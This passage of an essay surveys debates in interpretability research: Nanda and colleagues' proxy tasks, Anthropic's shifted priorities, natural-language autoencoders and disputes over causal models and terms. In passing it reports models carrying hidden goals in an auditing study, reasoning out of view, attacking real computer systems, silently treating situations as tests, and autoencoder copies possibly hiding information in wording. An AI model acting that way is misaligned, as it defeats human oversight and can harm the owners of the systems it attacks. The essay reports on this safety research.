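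Nanda and colleagues reply that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, test on different data and replace a task when progress on it no longer reflects progress towards the goal. They add that a proxy can test understanding directly. In one study, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. For a project that aims to explain something, any falsifiable prediction from the explanation can serve as the proxy.

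This answers the objection only in part. In the hidden-goal study, some researchers had planted the goal and so knew the right answer, and goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. Causal abstraction has the same weakness. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is also a proxy for understanding, and flexible maps can push it close to 100% even in untrained networks, so having a formal definition of a good explanation doesn't stop high scores from being too easy to reach.

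Another objection is that people can't plan the most important discoveries, so demanding visible progress will discourage the research that leads to them. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They all accept that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work, though they disagree about how much of it the field needs. They think it already attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it. They suggest that those who do explore set a limit of about two weeks, then check whether the findings help with any real task, even one they thought of afterwards.

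### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic kept the more ambitious aim for longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. The team now favours research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science at other levels of detail.

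The reasons are mostly changes in the models. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and its output may not reveal this.

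*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that is far removed from circuits research. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

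The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read. The two copies could in principle pass information through odd choices of wording, in which case an accurate reconstruction would be weak evidence that the description was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their cases with independent methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors for deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

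### What they still disagree about

The deepest disagreement is over whether an explanation has to be a causal model. Geiger and colleagues say it does, and MIB's causal variable track can't score a submission without a high-level model. Neither of the big company teams requires one. DeepMind's researchers will accept any method that does well on a good proxy task. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey's team follows its curiosity with features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, and is wary of concentrating on them. So the two companies, both on the circuits side, disagree about how much researchers should explore before their work is tested.

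They also differ over theory. DeepMind's team uses simple tools by default and wants a new method to be shown to work on a task, while Potts wants more theory. Reactions to Cammarata's October essay, which some researchers greeted as a historic advance, show the same difference in temperament. Potts told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). But the doubters weren't all NLP academics. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI risk, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

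The two approaches now use more similar vocabulary, but they still differ on some terms. Prakash and colleagues treat "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as two names for one technique, as Nanda does. Mueller and colleagues use "activation patching" for a wider group of techniques that includes setting activations to zero or adding noise, and keep "interchange intervention" for replacing activations with those from another input. The meaning of "mechanistic" is also unsettled. Mueller and colleagues cite the view that causal analysis and the search for locations set mechanistic interpretability apart. Nanda and colleagues say that their new programme isn't mechanistic interpretability, and that the label doesn't matter.

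Publishing habits have changed least. MIB appeared at ICML and the competition at BlackboxNLP, both with fixed data and public leaderboards. DeepMind announced its change of direction on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers disagreed with it in the comments. Anthropic announced its own change on the website where it publishes its circuits research.
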